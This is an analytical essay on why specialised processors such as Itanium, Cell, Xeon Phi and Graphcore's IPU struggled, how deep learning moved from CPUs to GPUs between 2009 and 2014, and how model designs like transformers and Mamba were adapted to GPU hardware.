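EE Journal blames Itanium's failure on the need to recompile software. Customers valued x86 because it ran their existing programs unchanged, while Itanium needed new versions. The first Itanium could run old x86 programs, but very slowly. In 2003 AMD released a processor that added 64-bit instructions to x86 and still ran old programs at full speed. Intel adopted the same extension a year later. Customers could then use far more memory, one of the main attractions of a 64-bit chip, while keeping their existing programs.

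Itanium's weakness was partly a flaw in the hardware design that people noticed as a software problem. If the compiler lacks information that exists only when the program runs, more programmers can't fully make up for it. Two comments fit this explanation, though they are only readers' comments. A reader on LWN (2023), a Linux news site, calls the plan a fantasy in which the compiler team promised to handle many of the hardware's difficulties and hoped to discover enough rules of thumb to do it. Another commenter, anton (2023), in *EPIC failure (to cancel the project when it was first failing)*, points out that compiler writers already knew the main scheduling techniques in the days of the Pentium, Intel's x86 chip of 1993.

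### Cell and Xeon Phi

Sony, Toshiba and IBM designed the Cell processor for the PlayStation 3, which went on sale in 2006. It had one ordinary core and eight small ones. The small cores had a combined peak of about 200 billion single-precision operations per second, several times that of a desktop processor of the time. Each had 256 kilobytes of memory for its program and data. An ordinary processor fills its fast memory automatically, but Cell programmers had to write instructions for every transfer.

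To multiply two large matrices, for example, a programmer could cut them into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers, each taking up 16 kilobytes. A core needs room for two input blocks, one block of results, and the next two inputs, so that it can calculate while they arrive. These five blocks take up 80 kilobytes, which fits easily. IBM's engineers reached about 98% of peak performance on matrix multiplication. Much of the code in a game jumps between objects scattered across memory, which made it far harder to arrange this way.

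Cell did well at first. Sony sold more than 87 million PlayStation 3 consoles, and in 2008 Roadrunner, a Los Alamos supercomputer that used a later version of the chip, became the first to pass a quadrillion operations per second on Linpack. But IBM dropped the planned successor in 2009, and Sony chose ordinary x86 cores from AMD for the PlayStation 4, even though the new console could not run PlayStation 3 games. Sony gave up Cell after it and its developers had spent years learning to program it, which suggests the difficulty of programming was a real cause. But better graphics chips had also taken over much of the work that Cell's small cores were useful for.

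Intel tried to avoid the problem by building Larrabee, a graphics chip, from many small x86 cores that programmers would already know how to use. Intel cancelled the graphics product in 2009, admitting that both the chip and its software were behind schedule. It then turned the design into Xeon Phi, an accelerator for scientific computing. The 2012 version had 60 cores and peaked at about one trillion double-precision operations per second.

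Familiar instructions made it easy to get a program running on Xeon Phi, but not to make it fast. Each core could work on eight double-precision numbers at once, so a program that used one core and handled one number at a time used only one of the chip's 480 arithmetic units. To get near the peak, programmers had to reorganise their code much as they would for a GPU, and Nvidia's K20X, released the same month, had a higher peak of 1.3 trillion operations per second. Xeon Phi made it easier to start porting a program, but it didn't offer enough speed to justify finishing. Specialists could make the chips work, and Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer with 48,000 of them, led the world ranking for three years. Intel cancelled the next generation in 2017 and soon ended the line.

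### Graphcore's IPU

Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, designed its Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) specifically for AI. The second version, from 2020, had 1,472 cores and 900 megabytes of memory on the chip, compared with 40 megabytes of shared cache on Nvidia's A100 of the same year. Graphcore expected models to run faster if their numbers never had to leave the chip. The IPU's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic was lower than the A100's, at 250 trillion operations per second compared with 312 trillion.

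The IPU's advantage depended largely on fitting a model's weights in the chip's own memory. At two bytes per weight, 900 megabytes hold 450 million weights. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion, enough to fill about 390 IPUs with no room left for the calculations. Weights that did not fit had to sit in slower memory outside the chip, and the IPU then lost much of its advantage.

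Graphcore also had to write its own software, Poplar, and connect it to PyTorch and other frameworks. In the MLPerf benchmark of December 2021, sixteen IPUs trained ResNet-50, a standard image model, in about 28 minutes, while eight A100s took about 29. Graphcore's own engineers had tuned the software for this test, so the result shows roughly what the hardware could do with good software on a small model that suited it. Customers with unusual models would have had to do more of the tuning themselves, for little gain over the established product.

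Graphcore lost about $205 million in 2022 on revenue of only $2.7 million. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought it in 2024 for about $600 million, according to press reports, which was less than investors had put in. Graphcore probably lost customers because of software lock-in, but even a complete set of free, well-tuned kernels would not have given it a large lead over Nvidia.

### How long a lead lasts

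If ordinary chips improve by a fraction g each year and a specialised chip stays the same, a lead of r times lasts ln(r)/ln(1 + g) years. The table uses the fast and slow rates of progress from Thompson and Spanuth's model, plus an intermediate rate of doubling every two years.

| Initial lead | 48% a year | Doubling every two years | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 years | 2 years | 9 years |
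| 5 times | 4.1 years | 4.6 years | 21 years |
| 10 times | 5.9 years | 6.6 years | 30 years |

A new chip's lead over ordinary chips begins to shrink before anybody can buy it. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. Suppose a company starts work on a design that would be five times as fast as today's ordinary chips. If those chips improve by 48% a year, the new chip will be only 1.5 times as fast when it goes on sale three years later. If customers then need a year to port their programs, the lead will be almost gone. At 8% a year, the new chip would still be 3.7 times as fast when the port was finished. A year of porting can therefore ruin a new chip when ordinary chips are improving quickly, even if the same work would do little harm when they are improving slowly.

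General-purpose processors no longer improve as quickly as they once did, but this does not help a new AI chip much, because it competes with GPUs. Nvidia's H100, which followed the A100 in 2022, had a peak of nearly one quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, about three times that of the A100 and four times that of the 2020 IPU. A newcomer to AI hardware therefore faces a problem similar to the one Symbolics faced in the 1980s, when general-purpose processors were improving rapidly.

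A new processor that improves as fast as its rival keeps its lead for as long as its maker can pay for new generations. Symbolics sold too few machines to pay for them. A new device might also start with a much larger lead. Against GPUs that doubled in speed every two years, a hundredfold lead would last 13 years even if the device never improved, which is ample time to port software to it. None of the failed processors described here had a lead close to that size on most of its customers' work, so their histories are a poor guide to how a device with such a lead would fare.

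### Apple's move to its own chips

Apple had no such lead when it replaced the Intel processors in its Macs with its own, but it succeeded. It announced the change in June 2020, sold the first Macs with its M1 chip that November, and replaced the last Intel model in 2023. The new chips use the Arm instruction set, so they can't directly run programs compiled for Intel's x86.

Apple dealt with this through Rosetta 2, software that translates an existing program's x86 instructions into Arm instructions. It does most of the translation before the program first runs and stores the result, then translates any code the program creates while running. Arm and x86 chips also have different rules about the order in which one core's changes to memory become visible to other cores, and a translator normally has to add extra instructions to imitate the x86 rules. Apple designed its chips so that they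 can switch to the x86 rules, which makes those extra instructions unnecessary.

In early tests, translated programs ran at roughly 80% of the speed of native ones. In the switching rule, e was about 0.8 on the first day and F was close to zero for the user. If a native program ran 1.5 times as fast on the new Mac as on the old one, the translated version would run 1.2 times as fast. Users gained immediately, and developers could release native versions when it suited them.

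Apple also had unusual control over the Mac. It made the computers, operating system and main programming tools, and had already moved to new processors twice, in the 1990s and 2000s. It could stop selling Intel Macs, so developers knew customers would move. A start-up with a new AI chip can't take Nvidia's GPUs off the market. Google's position is more like Apple's, because it makes both its TPUs and much of the software that runs on them.

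However, controlling the software does not make up for a chip that is too slow. HP sold Itanium servers with its own operating system and could move customers from its older processors to Itanium. This kept Itanium in production until 2021, but hardly anyone else adopted it.

Rosetta 2's task was also easier than translating software for new AI hardware would be. Arm and x86 processors both carry out ordinary sequences of instructions and manage their fast memory automatically. A literal translation of a GPU kernel would keep its tuning for the old chip even where that tuning no longer helped. An analog or photonic device may have no equivalent for many of the kernel's instructions.

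### The limits of case histories

These processors are not a fair sample. Writers remember Itanium because Intel and HP spent billions on it and the forecasts were so wrong, while chips that failed quietly for other reasons get little attention. A list of failures also leaves out hardware that needed new software and succeeded, such as the GPU. Nobody can calculate from such a list how often a good chip fails for lack of software.

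No one observed the same chip with better software. Hooker makes a similar point about research ideas, that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The Lisp benchmarks and Graphcore's MLPerf result help a little because they show what the machines did with reasonably mature software, but only for a few programs.

Much of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the explanation. Withington was defending a product that his employer still sold, and Weinreb had left Symbolics to start another company. People also disagree about what counts as failure. Gilliam, who has studied DARPA's early investments in parallel computing, notes that some people consider the Connection Machine a success and others an abject failure. The machine's maker went bankrupt, but AI now normally runs on large arrays of processors that apply one operation to many pieces of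 data.

The causes also affect one another. A chip that costs too much sells badly, so its maker has less money for compilers and other companies have no reason to write programs for it. A few years later the software is poor, and customers give that as their reason for not buying the chip. Anyone who interviewed them would conclude that poor software caused the chip to fail, although a lower price might have brought in enough sales to fund better software.

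## How deep learning moved from CPUs to GPUs, 2009–2014

GPUs also needed new software, but deep learning researchers still adopted them. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. In 2008 researchers did nearly all of it on CPUs (central processing units), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. By 2014 most entrants in the field's best-known image competition used GPUs. This is the closest precedent for a new device taking over AI computing, and the researchers who switched documented their gains well.

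### Neural networks before and after CUDA

Until 2007 a programmer could use a GPU only by turning the problem into graphics operations, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues explain in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). To multiply two tables of numbers, for example, the programmer stored them as images and had the card draw a third. Such code was hard to write and debug. A few groups built neural networks this way in 2005 and 2006, but their speed-ups were modest. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues' convolutional network, which applied the same small filters across a whole image, ran about four times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU, according to Wikipedia.

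Nvidia announced CUDA in late 2006 and released the first version in 2007. Programmers could then write GPU programs in a language close to C and call ready-made routines for matrix arithmetic.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford compared a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores and a gigabyte of memory, with the dual-core CPU in the same computer. They trained two-layer networks on each to find patterns in unlabelled images. On the largest network, with 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took almost 35 hours. The GPU was 73 times as fast on that network but only 13 times as fast on the smallest. They also trained a four-layer network with about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks. The earlier networks they listed for comparison had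 between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

Getting these speeds meant reorganising the program. Moving data to and from the card was slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the GPU took 20 milliseconds including transfers, and the calculation itself took only 0.5% of that time. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card during training and sent the examples over in large batches. They used existing GPU libraries for the matrix arithmetic. Sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few basic patterns, was harder to split into parallel steps, so they designed a new algorithm for it. This ran 5 to 15 times as fast on the GPU as the older method did on the CPU.

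A year later, in Lugano, Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card to train networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their networks had 1.3 to 12.1 million weights and took 23 to 115 hours to train. The card ran the training calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU, so the longest run would otherwise have taken around six months. One network misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method, even though the training algorithm was decades old. They wrote the GPU code themselves and moved only the slowest part of the routine that distorted the training images to the GPU. Their follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reported a GPU speedup of more than 50 times.

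### Why Intel measured a much smaller gap

In June 2010, researchers at Intel, the leading CPU maker, published *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, which re-examined claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs (Lee, Kim et al., 2010). They ran 14 common calculations on a GTX 280 GPU and on Intel's four-core Core i7-960 CPU. After they tuned the code for both chips, the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average, and it was slower than the CPU on two of the calculations. On matrix multiplication, which matters most for neural networks, the GPU reached 364 billion operations per second and the CPU reached 94 billion, a ratio of 3.9.

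Lee and colleagues explained that many earlier studies had compared optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code, and that some had used a weak CPU. One study had found a GPU 114 times as fast as a CPU on a fluid simulation. After Lee's team spread the CPU version over all the cores, rearranged its data and used instructions that handle several numbers at once, the GPU was only 5 times as fast.

A rough calculation suggests that the Stanford figures had a similar cause. The training method takes about ten arithmetic operations per weight for each example. On the network with 45 million weights, the GPU performed about 260 billion operations per second and the CPU about 3.6 billion. A dual-core chip at that clock speed could perform at most about 50 billion, so the CPU was running at about 7% of its peak. If the CPU had come as close to its peak as Intel's chip did on matrix multiplication,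 the GPU would have been only five or six times as fast. The GPU would have been about three times as fast as the Core i7, which had twice as many cores.

Raina and colleagues used a highly optimised library for their CPU runs, and they attributed the larger speed-ups to the GPU's efficiency on big matrices. But when the network grew about ninefold, from 4.2 million weights to 36.9 million, the GPU's time rose 7.5-fold and the CPU's rose 31-fold. If the CPU's time had grown only in proportion to the number of weights, the GPU's speed-up on the larger network would have been 19-fold instead of 68-fold. The CPU may have been waiting for data from memory.

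Cireşan and colleagues had considered two ways to speed up training on the CPU. They thought spreading the work over several cores would not be easy, and they considered the fourfold gain from handling four numbers at once too small. If their CPU program did neither, a perfectly tuned version on their quad-core chip could have been 16 times as fast, reducing the GPU's advantage from a factor of 40 to 2.5. Slow memory would probably have kept a real program from gaining that much.

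Intel's comparison has weaknesses too. The blogger mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that the GTX 280 was two years old, while the Core i7 was recent. Lee and colleagues also left out the time to move data to and from the card, but this omission favoured the GPU. In *GPU Computing II*, Feldman (2010) describes a similar comparison by Richard Vuduc and four colleagues at Georgia Tech, who found that, with equal tuning, two quad-core CPUs roughly matched one or two GPUs.

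Nvidia spokesperson Andy Keane replied in the Tom's Hardware article *Intel* that the real myth was that any developer could easily speed up a program on a multi-core CPU. Nvidia had an interest in saying this, but the Stanford and Lugano results support his claim. Intel's figures are closer to the real advantage of GPU hardware, but a researcher choosing a chip in 2010 would have cared more about how fast the available programs ran.

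The GPU therefore benefited from poor CPU software for neural networks. A new device today would not have this advantage, because it would compete with GPU software that Nvidia has tuned for years.

### From a thousand machines to three

In 2012 the largest networks still ran on CPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes one with more than a billion weights, which learned to detect objects such as faces from unlabelled images. Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained it for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. They presented the work in 2012, but few other researchers had access to enough machines to repeat it.

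In autumn 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet competition to label photographs. Their convolutional network, later called AlexNet, had about 60 million weights. According to Nvidia (2015), they trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 16% of photographs, compared with 28% for the 2010 winner and 26% for the 2011 winner.

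Rob Fergus of New York University, who built similar networks, said GPUs were 50 times as fast as CPUs for this work, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They're Seeing*. At that ratio, the Toronto team would have needed about nine months on a CPU. Krizhevsky had written his own GPU code for convolution and then shared it publicly, as Packt notes, so other teams did not have to repeat the hardest part of the port.

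The next year, Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated part of Google's experiment on three servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). They trained a network of similar size in a couple of days.

The drop from 1,000 machines to three exaggerates the advantage of the chips. Twelve cards running at about 800 billion operations per second each would deliver just under 10 trillion in total. In theory, about 400 CPU cores of the kind Intel tested could match that, so most of the 16,000 cores' capacity must have been idle or used for other work. Coates and colleagues also linked their servers with InfiniBand, a fast type of network. Copying a gigabyte of weights between machines over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least 8 seconds, while the GPU needed only milliseconds to process each image.

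Porting the software to GPUs took skilled work. The first version of a central kernel ran at 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Coates and colleagues then altered the network so that groups of neurons took input from the same patch of an image. This turned the computation into ordinary matrix multiplications, and the main kernels reached 700 to 885 billion operations per second.

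They also used 16 servers to train a network with 11.2 billion weights, but it was no better than the smaller one. The larger network's best face detector was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the smaller network's. The extra computing power was of little use until researchers found better algorithms or network designs for it.

| Group and year | Hardware | Weights | Training time | Reported speed-up over a CPU |
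|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2009 | 1 GTX 280 | About 100 million | About a day | 9 to 73 times, depending on the network |
| Lugano, 2010 | 1 GTX 280 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 40 times |
| Google, 2012 | 16,000 CPU cores | More than 1 billion | 3 days | – |
| Toronto, 2012 | 2 GTX 580s | About 60 million | 5 to 6 days | None reported |
| Stanford, 2013 | 12 GTX 680s | 1.8 billion | A couple of days | 3 machines instead of 1,000 |
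| Stanford, 2013 | 64 GTX 680s | 11.2 billion | About 3 days | – |

### cuDNN

Up to this point, each group wrote its own GPU kernels or borrowed another group's, and somebody had to retune them for every new generation of chip. Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia researcher who had worked on the 2013 Stanford system, wanted to replace this duplicated effort with a shared library. According to Air Mail, Nvidia's software team panned his prototype early in 2013. Nvidia nevertheless released the library, cuDNN, in September 2014, after Catanzaro had moved to the Chinese company Baidu.

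Nvidia (2014) advertised that training with cuDNN was up to 10 times as fast as training on CPUs alone, a much smaller speedup than those from Stanford and Lugano. The gain over existing GPU code was smaller still. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) report in *cuDNN* that the library sped up a standard model by 36% in Caffe, a popular framework from Berkeley. It ran between 0.8 and 2.25 times as fast as the second version of Krizhevsky's code, depending on how many images the GPU processed at once.

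cuDNN mattered more for the cost of later ports. Chetlur and colleagues tested five typical network layers on two generations of GPU. The library reached 23–35% of peak on the older one and 30–51% on the newer one, and users did not have to retune anything. Programmers could now train a standard convolutional network without writing any parallel code. Caffe's developers could add cuDNN without changing the core of the framework, and Nvidia reported when it announced the second version that Theano and Torch, two other leading frameworks, had adopted it as well. From then on Nvidia paid for much of the tuning that researchers had done themselves, and any rival chip had to offer an equivalent library.

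### How long the move took

According to a chart compiled by Nvidia, the number of ImageNet entries that used GPUs grew each year, and the company describes GPU use in the competition as widespread from 2012 onwards. Chetlur and colleagues, most of whom worked for Nvidia, write that the majority of entries in 2014 used GPUs. Nvidia provided hardware to teams that needed it in 2013 and 2014, which probably sped up the move to GPUs.

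The length of the lag depends on which demonstration comes first:

| Starting point | Date | Time until most ImageNet entries used GPUs (August 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks programmed as graphics | 2005 | About 9 years |
| First version of CUDA | 2007 | About 7 years |
| Stanford's results with CUDA | June 2009 | About 5 years |
| Toronto's ImageNet win | October 2012 | Under 2 years |

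The five years from the Stanford results are the best measure of the time from first demonstration to general use, but software did not cause all of that delay. The ImageNet winners in 2010 and 2011 did not use neural networks, so they had little reason to want a GPU for training them. After the Toronto team showed that a deep network could win, most entrants switched within two years. They did not wait for cuDNN, which Nvidia released a few weeks after teams submitted their 2014 entries, because Krizhevsky's code and the early frameworks were good enough.

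Whether GPUs brought a jump in compute depends on whose figures are used. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, a 73-fold gain equals about 12 years of progress, which exceeds the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Intel's 3.9-fold gain equals about four years. The GTX 280 cost about $650 at launch and the Core i7-960 about $560, so the gain per dollar was slightly smaller than either figure. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in ImageNet error rates, although the trend before AlexNet covers only two years.

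### Why a new device could take longer

GPUs were already in mass production when deep learning researchers began using them. IT Brief points out that Nvidia had long sold the cards to gamers, who had in effect paid for the chips' design and production. A research group could buy one for a few hundred dollars, and if the experiment failed, the group lost little and Nvidia still had its main business. A photonic or analog device would probably have no such market, so its maker would have to build production lines before knowing how many AI developers would buy it.

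The field was also small, and its programs were simple. A handful of people at Stanford, Lugano and Toronto did the early ports, and most of their networks relied on a few operations, mainly matrix multiplication and convolution. Today a chipmaker has to support many more operations, as well as communication among thousands of chips. But it can reach many models with one port by connecting its device to PyTorch, while the early researchers had no common framework that worked on both CPUs and GPUs.

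Researchers could also move to GPUs one step at a time. A GPU sat in the same computer as the CPU and used the same kind of floating-point numbers, so Cireşan and colleagues could port one slow calculation and leave the rest alone. An analog or photonic accelerator could also sit beside a conventional chip, but its results would contain physical noise, so developers might have to change how they train a model before they could rely on the accelerator for even one step.

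For these reasons, two years is probably optimistic for a move to a device based on a new physical principle, even without counting the time needed to manufacture it. The main reason to expect a faster move is that more money is now available. University groups did much of the early GPU work on gaming cards, while a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable models) could assign hundreds of engineers to a device that promised a similar gain.

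## How model designs came to fit GPUs

Most of the neural networks that researchers moved to GPUs around 2010 were older than CUDA and had not been designed for graphics cards. Later researchers trained nearly everything on GPUs and kept the designs that ran well there. A new device therefore has to compete with GPUs at running models that suit GPUs, as well as with GPU software.

### Hooker's argument

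Hooker begins with the cost of a new chip, which takes $30–80 million to develop and, by an estimate she cites, pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore speed up operations that already earn money, above all matrix multiplication. Researchers whose ideas use those operations can run bigger experiments and get better results. Their success attracts other researchers and gives chipmakers more reason to speed up the same operations. Ideas that need other operations run slowly, so they look worse than they might be.

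Hooker's main example is deep learning itself. By 1989 researchers had both convolutional networks and backpropagation, the usual method of training them, but the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker blames most of the delay on CPUs, which were bad at matrix multiplication. She probably overstates the hardware's role, since in Intel's tests a well-tuned 2010 CPU was only about four times slower than a GPU at this task. Poor CPU software and a shortage of training data must also have contributed.

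She also predicts that specialised chips will put researchers with unusual ideas at a greater disadvantage. Suppose two experiments each take 30 days on a CPU. A new chip runs the first, which uses common operations, 100 times as fast, and the second, which uses unusual ones, only 5 times as fast. The first now takes about 7 hours and the second takes 6 days. Both are faster than before, but the unusual experiment now takes 20 times as long as the other.

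Hooker acknowledges that chipmakers adapt to an idea, but only once enough people agree that it is useful. Her example is pruning, in which engineers delete individual weights from a trained network. Chips in 2020 gained little from pruning, but she expected later chips to take advantage of it.

### Capsule networks

Hooker's best modern evidence comes from Barham and Isard's *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). They had been working on capsule networks, a design for recognising images. A capsule outputs a small group of numbers that can describe an object's position and angle, instead of the single number that an ordinary artificial neuron outputs.

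Convolution over capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) describes the operation as many multiplications of small matrices, followed by a step that combines the results. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices in 16-by-16 tiles, using 4,096 multiplications for each pair of tiles. If a programmer pads two 4-by-4 matrices with zeros to fill the tiles, only 64 of those multiplications are needed.

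In principle, a compiler could generate a new kernel for the capsule operation. Barham and Isard tried two compilers, Tensor Comprehensions and PlaidML, but both could handle only small fragments of code. Even for an ordinary convolution, an hour of automatic search produced code about eight times slower than it should have been. Tensor Comprehensions beat one piece of hand-tuned CUDA code, but the search took around 17 minutes for a single kernel, and a whole model needs many. The fastest method was to build capsules from operations already in TensorFlow and PyTorch, but this required copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

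Barham and Isard concluded that the frameworks suited models built from a few hand-tuned operations, and that speed dropped suddenly when researchers tried anything else. They called this inflexibility "a real brake on innovative research" and wanted compilers that could quickly produce adequate code for any operation.

Other programmers did speed up capsule networks. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, used one of the same compilers to make training 2.2 times faster, and the 2021 paper reports a fourfold speedup from custom CUDA code. Capsule networks may also have lost for other reasons. Their supporters believed them to be more robust than convolutional networks, but Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, examined the five main differences between the designs and concluded that they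 were not. The capsule example therefore strongly supports the claim that unusual ideas are harder to test, but it is only weak evidence that GPUs kept a better idea from winning.

### Why transformers run well on GPUs

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all large language models. Its central operation, attention, lets each token draw on the others in a text. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) writes it in three steps:

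S = QKᵀ/√d, P = softmax(S), O = PV.

Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token, and d is the length of a row in Q or K. The first product gives every pair of tokens a score. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and scales the results so that each token's weights add up to one. The second product uses those weights to average the rows of V. Two of the three steps are matrix products, and most of the remaining work in a transformer is multiplying tokens by large weight matrices.

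Large matrix products suit GPUs because they require a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip moves. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. If the chip reads both inputs once and writes the result once, at two bytes per number, it moves 6n² bytes, so it performs n/3 operations per byte.

| Task, with 16-bit numbers | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices | 1,365 |
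| Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices | 1.3 |
| Multiplying one token by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix | 1 |

An Nvidia H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, according to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026). The largest product in the table easily exceeds that, but the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory when it computes the other two.

Transformers also turn training into large matrix products. Recurrent networks, the leading design for text before 2017, read one token at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one. During training the whole text is known in advance, so a transformer can process thousands of tokens together. A passage of 4,096 tokens becomes a matrix product like the first one in the table. A recurrent network needs 4,096 steps for the same passage, although it can process several passages in parallel.

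### Designing for the chip

Attention still required GPUs to move a lot of data. A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million pairs of tokens, so the table of scores takes up about 134 megabytes for each of a layer's many attention heads. The fast memory on the chip can't hold that much, so early programs wrote the table to slower memory and read it back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, instead computes the table in small tiles that fit on the chip. It keeps a running maximum and a running total for each token, which is enough to compute softmax without storing the whole table. FlashAttention moves far less data and gives the same result apart from rounding.

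Programmers have had to redesign the FlashAttention kernel as GPUs changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips doubled the speed of matrix multiplication without a similar gain for exponentials. In a typical attention head, each score takes 512 matrix operations and one exponential. Each of the B200's 148 processors can do roughly 8,200 matrix operations and 16 exponentials per clock cycle, so the two steps take about the same time. The fourth version of FlashAttention therefore computes some of the exponentials with polynomials, which run on other arithmetic units. Nvidia also changed the chip, and *FLAMIA* (2026) lists the later B300 at 32 exponentials per cycle. Nvidia's customers run so much attention that even a small bottleneck in it justifies changing the hardware, which is the feedback that Hooker described.

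State-space models started further from what GPUs do well. They summarise everything read so far in a state of fixed size and update it with each token, so long texts don't need an ever-growing store of past tokens. A simple version of the update is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where h is the state, a controls how much of it survives and b is the new input. This looks as sequential as a recurrent network. But two updates in a row can be merged into one, with a = a₂a₁ and b = a₂b₁ + b₂. A GPU can merge neighbouring pairs at the same time, then merge the merged pairs, and reach the end of eight steps in three rounds. Programmers call this a parallel scan.

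Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, relied on such a scan. According to *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), Mamba's kernel loads the inputs into fast on-chip memory, runs the scan there and writes back only the output. It discards the intermediate states and recalculates them later in training, because repeating the arithmetic is faster than storing and fetching them.

The scan could not use the GPU's matrix units, so the designers of Mamba-2 changed the model. They made all the numbers in a state fade at the same rate, which let them rewrite the whole sequence of updates as matrix products. Training became faster and simpler, but Lahoti and colleagues, who include Mamba's original designers, say the change reduced the model's expressive power. This is unusually direct evidence for Hooker's argument, because researchers gave up some of that power to make the model train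 faster on the chips they had.

Mamba-2 also used GPUs inefficiently when it generated text. *ReplaySSM* (2026) counts five operations for each number in the state, which the chip must both read and write, or 1.25 operations per byte with 16-bit numbers. Lahoti and colleagues put the figure at about 2.5, which matches the same calculation if each number moves only once. Serving more users at once doesn't help, because each has a separate state, whereas users of a transformer can share each reading of the weights. For Mamba-3, Lahoti and colleagues replaced part of the update with a matrix product, which allows up to four times as many operations per step in about the same time. At 1.5 billion weights, the model scored 2.2 percentage points above a transformer on language tests.

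Number formats have followed the hardware too. Storing a weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it needs, and recent GPUs can multiply 8-bit and 4-bit numbers much faster than 16-bit ones. The usual 4-bit format has only eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6, so the software stores a scale with each block of numbers. With a scale of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.012 is stored as 1 and a weight of 0.058 as 6. Developers who train a model around such a format choose block sizes and rounding rules that their chip supports. A chip without the format can convert the numbers, but it loses some or all of the speedup.

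*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hardware influenced a whole model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, using 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work. To save memory, it compressed the keys and values that attention stores for every past token to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. On a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, a conversation of 128,000 tokens then takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 66.

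DeepSeek-V3 also uses a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the model's weights. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, so training takes about a tenth as much computing per token as for the Llama model. But the chips must constantly send tokens to one another. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an InfiniBand network would limit the model to 67 tokens per second for each user, while Nvidia's fastest links could in theory allow about 1,200. They planned for this traffic from the start by splitting the work into two batches, so that the chips can process one while sending data for the other. A new chip with excellent arithmetic but slow links would run this model poorly.

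### A device without models

A company that ports a transformer to a new device may gain little speed, even if it rewrites every kernel perfectly. Suppose the transformer spends 90% of its time on a GPU computing matrix products, and the new device is 100 times as fast as the GPU at everything else but no faster at those products. The whole model would run only 1.11 times as fast. To gain more, someone would have to design a model that uses what the device does well, train it and show that it matches the best transformers.

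Neuromorphic devices are the clearest case of hardware that transformers fit poorly. These devices normally save energy by leaving circuits idle, but a standard transformer passes every token through large, dense matrices, so running one unchanged would keep nearly all of those circuits busy.

The GPU did not have this problem, because existing networks already suited it. The time it takes to invent a good model is much harder to predict than the time it takes to write kernels, and hiring more engineers may not shorten it much. Researchers would also have to do the early work on small prototypes or slow GPU simulations of the device. In the switching rule, this research raises both the cost of the port, F, and the delay, d, and makes failure more likely.

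### Did matrix multiplication win on merit?

Matrix multiplication may dominate because it is a good way to build learning systems. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe this view on the blog Computer Architecture Today, though they worry it may be wrong. They cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the end. On that view, deep learning beat its rivals on merit, and concentrating on one kind of hardware speeds up progress for everyone. But they argue that researchers now turn problems into matrix products because the available tools make it worthwhile, and that nobody has shown that every part of intelligence can take that form.

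Some ideas said to have lost the hardware lottery are unconvincing examples. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that a lack of efficient hardware might lead the field to neglect text diffusion, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. But text diffusion models are usually transformers, and working on many tokens together raises the arithmetic per byte of data moved. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) accepts that GPUs helped transformers dominate research but points out that this doesn't make the alternatives superior.

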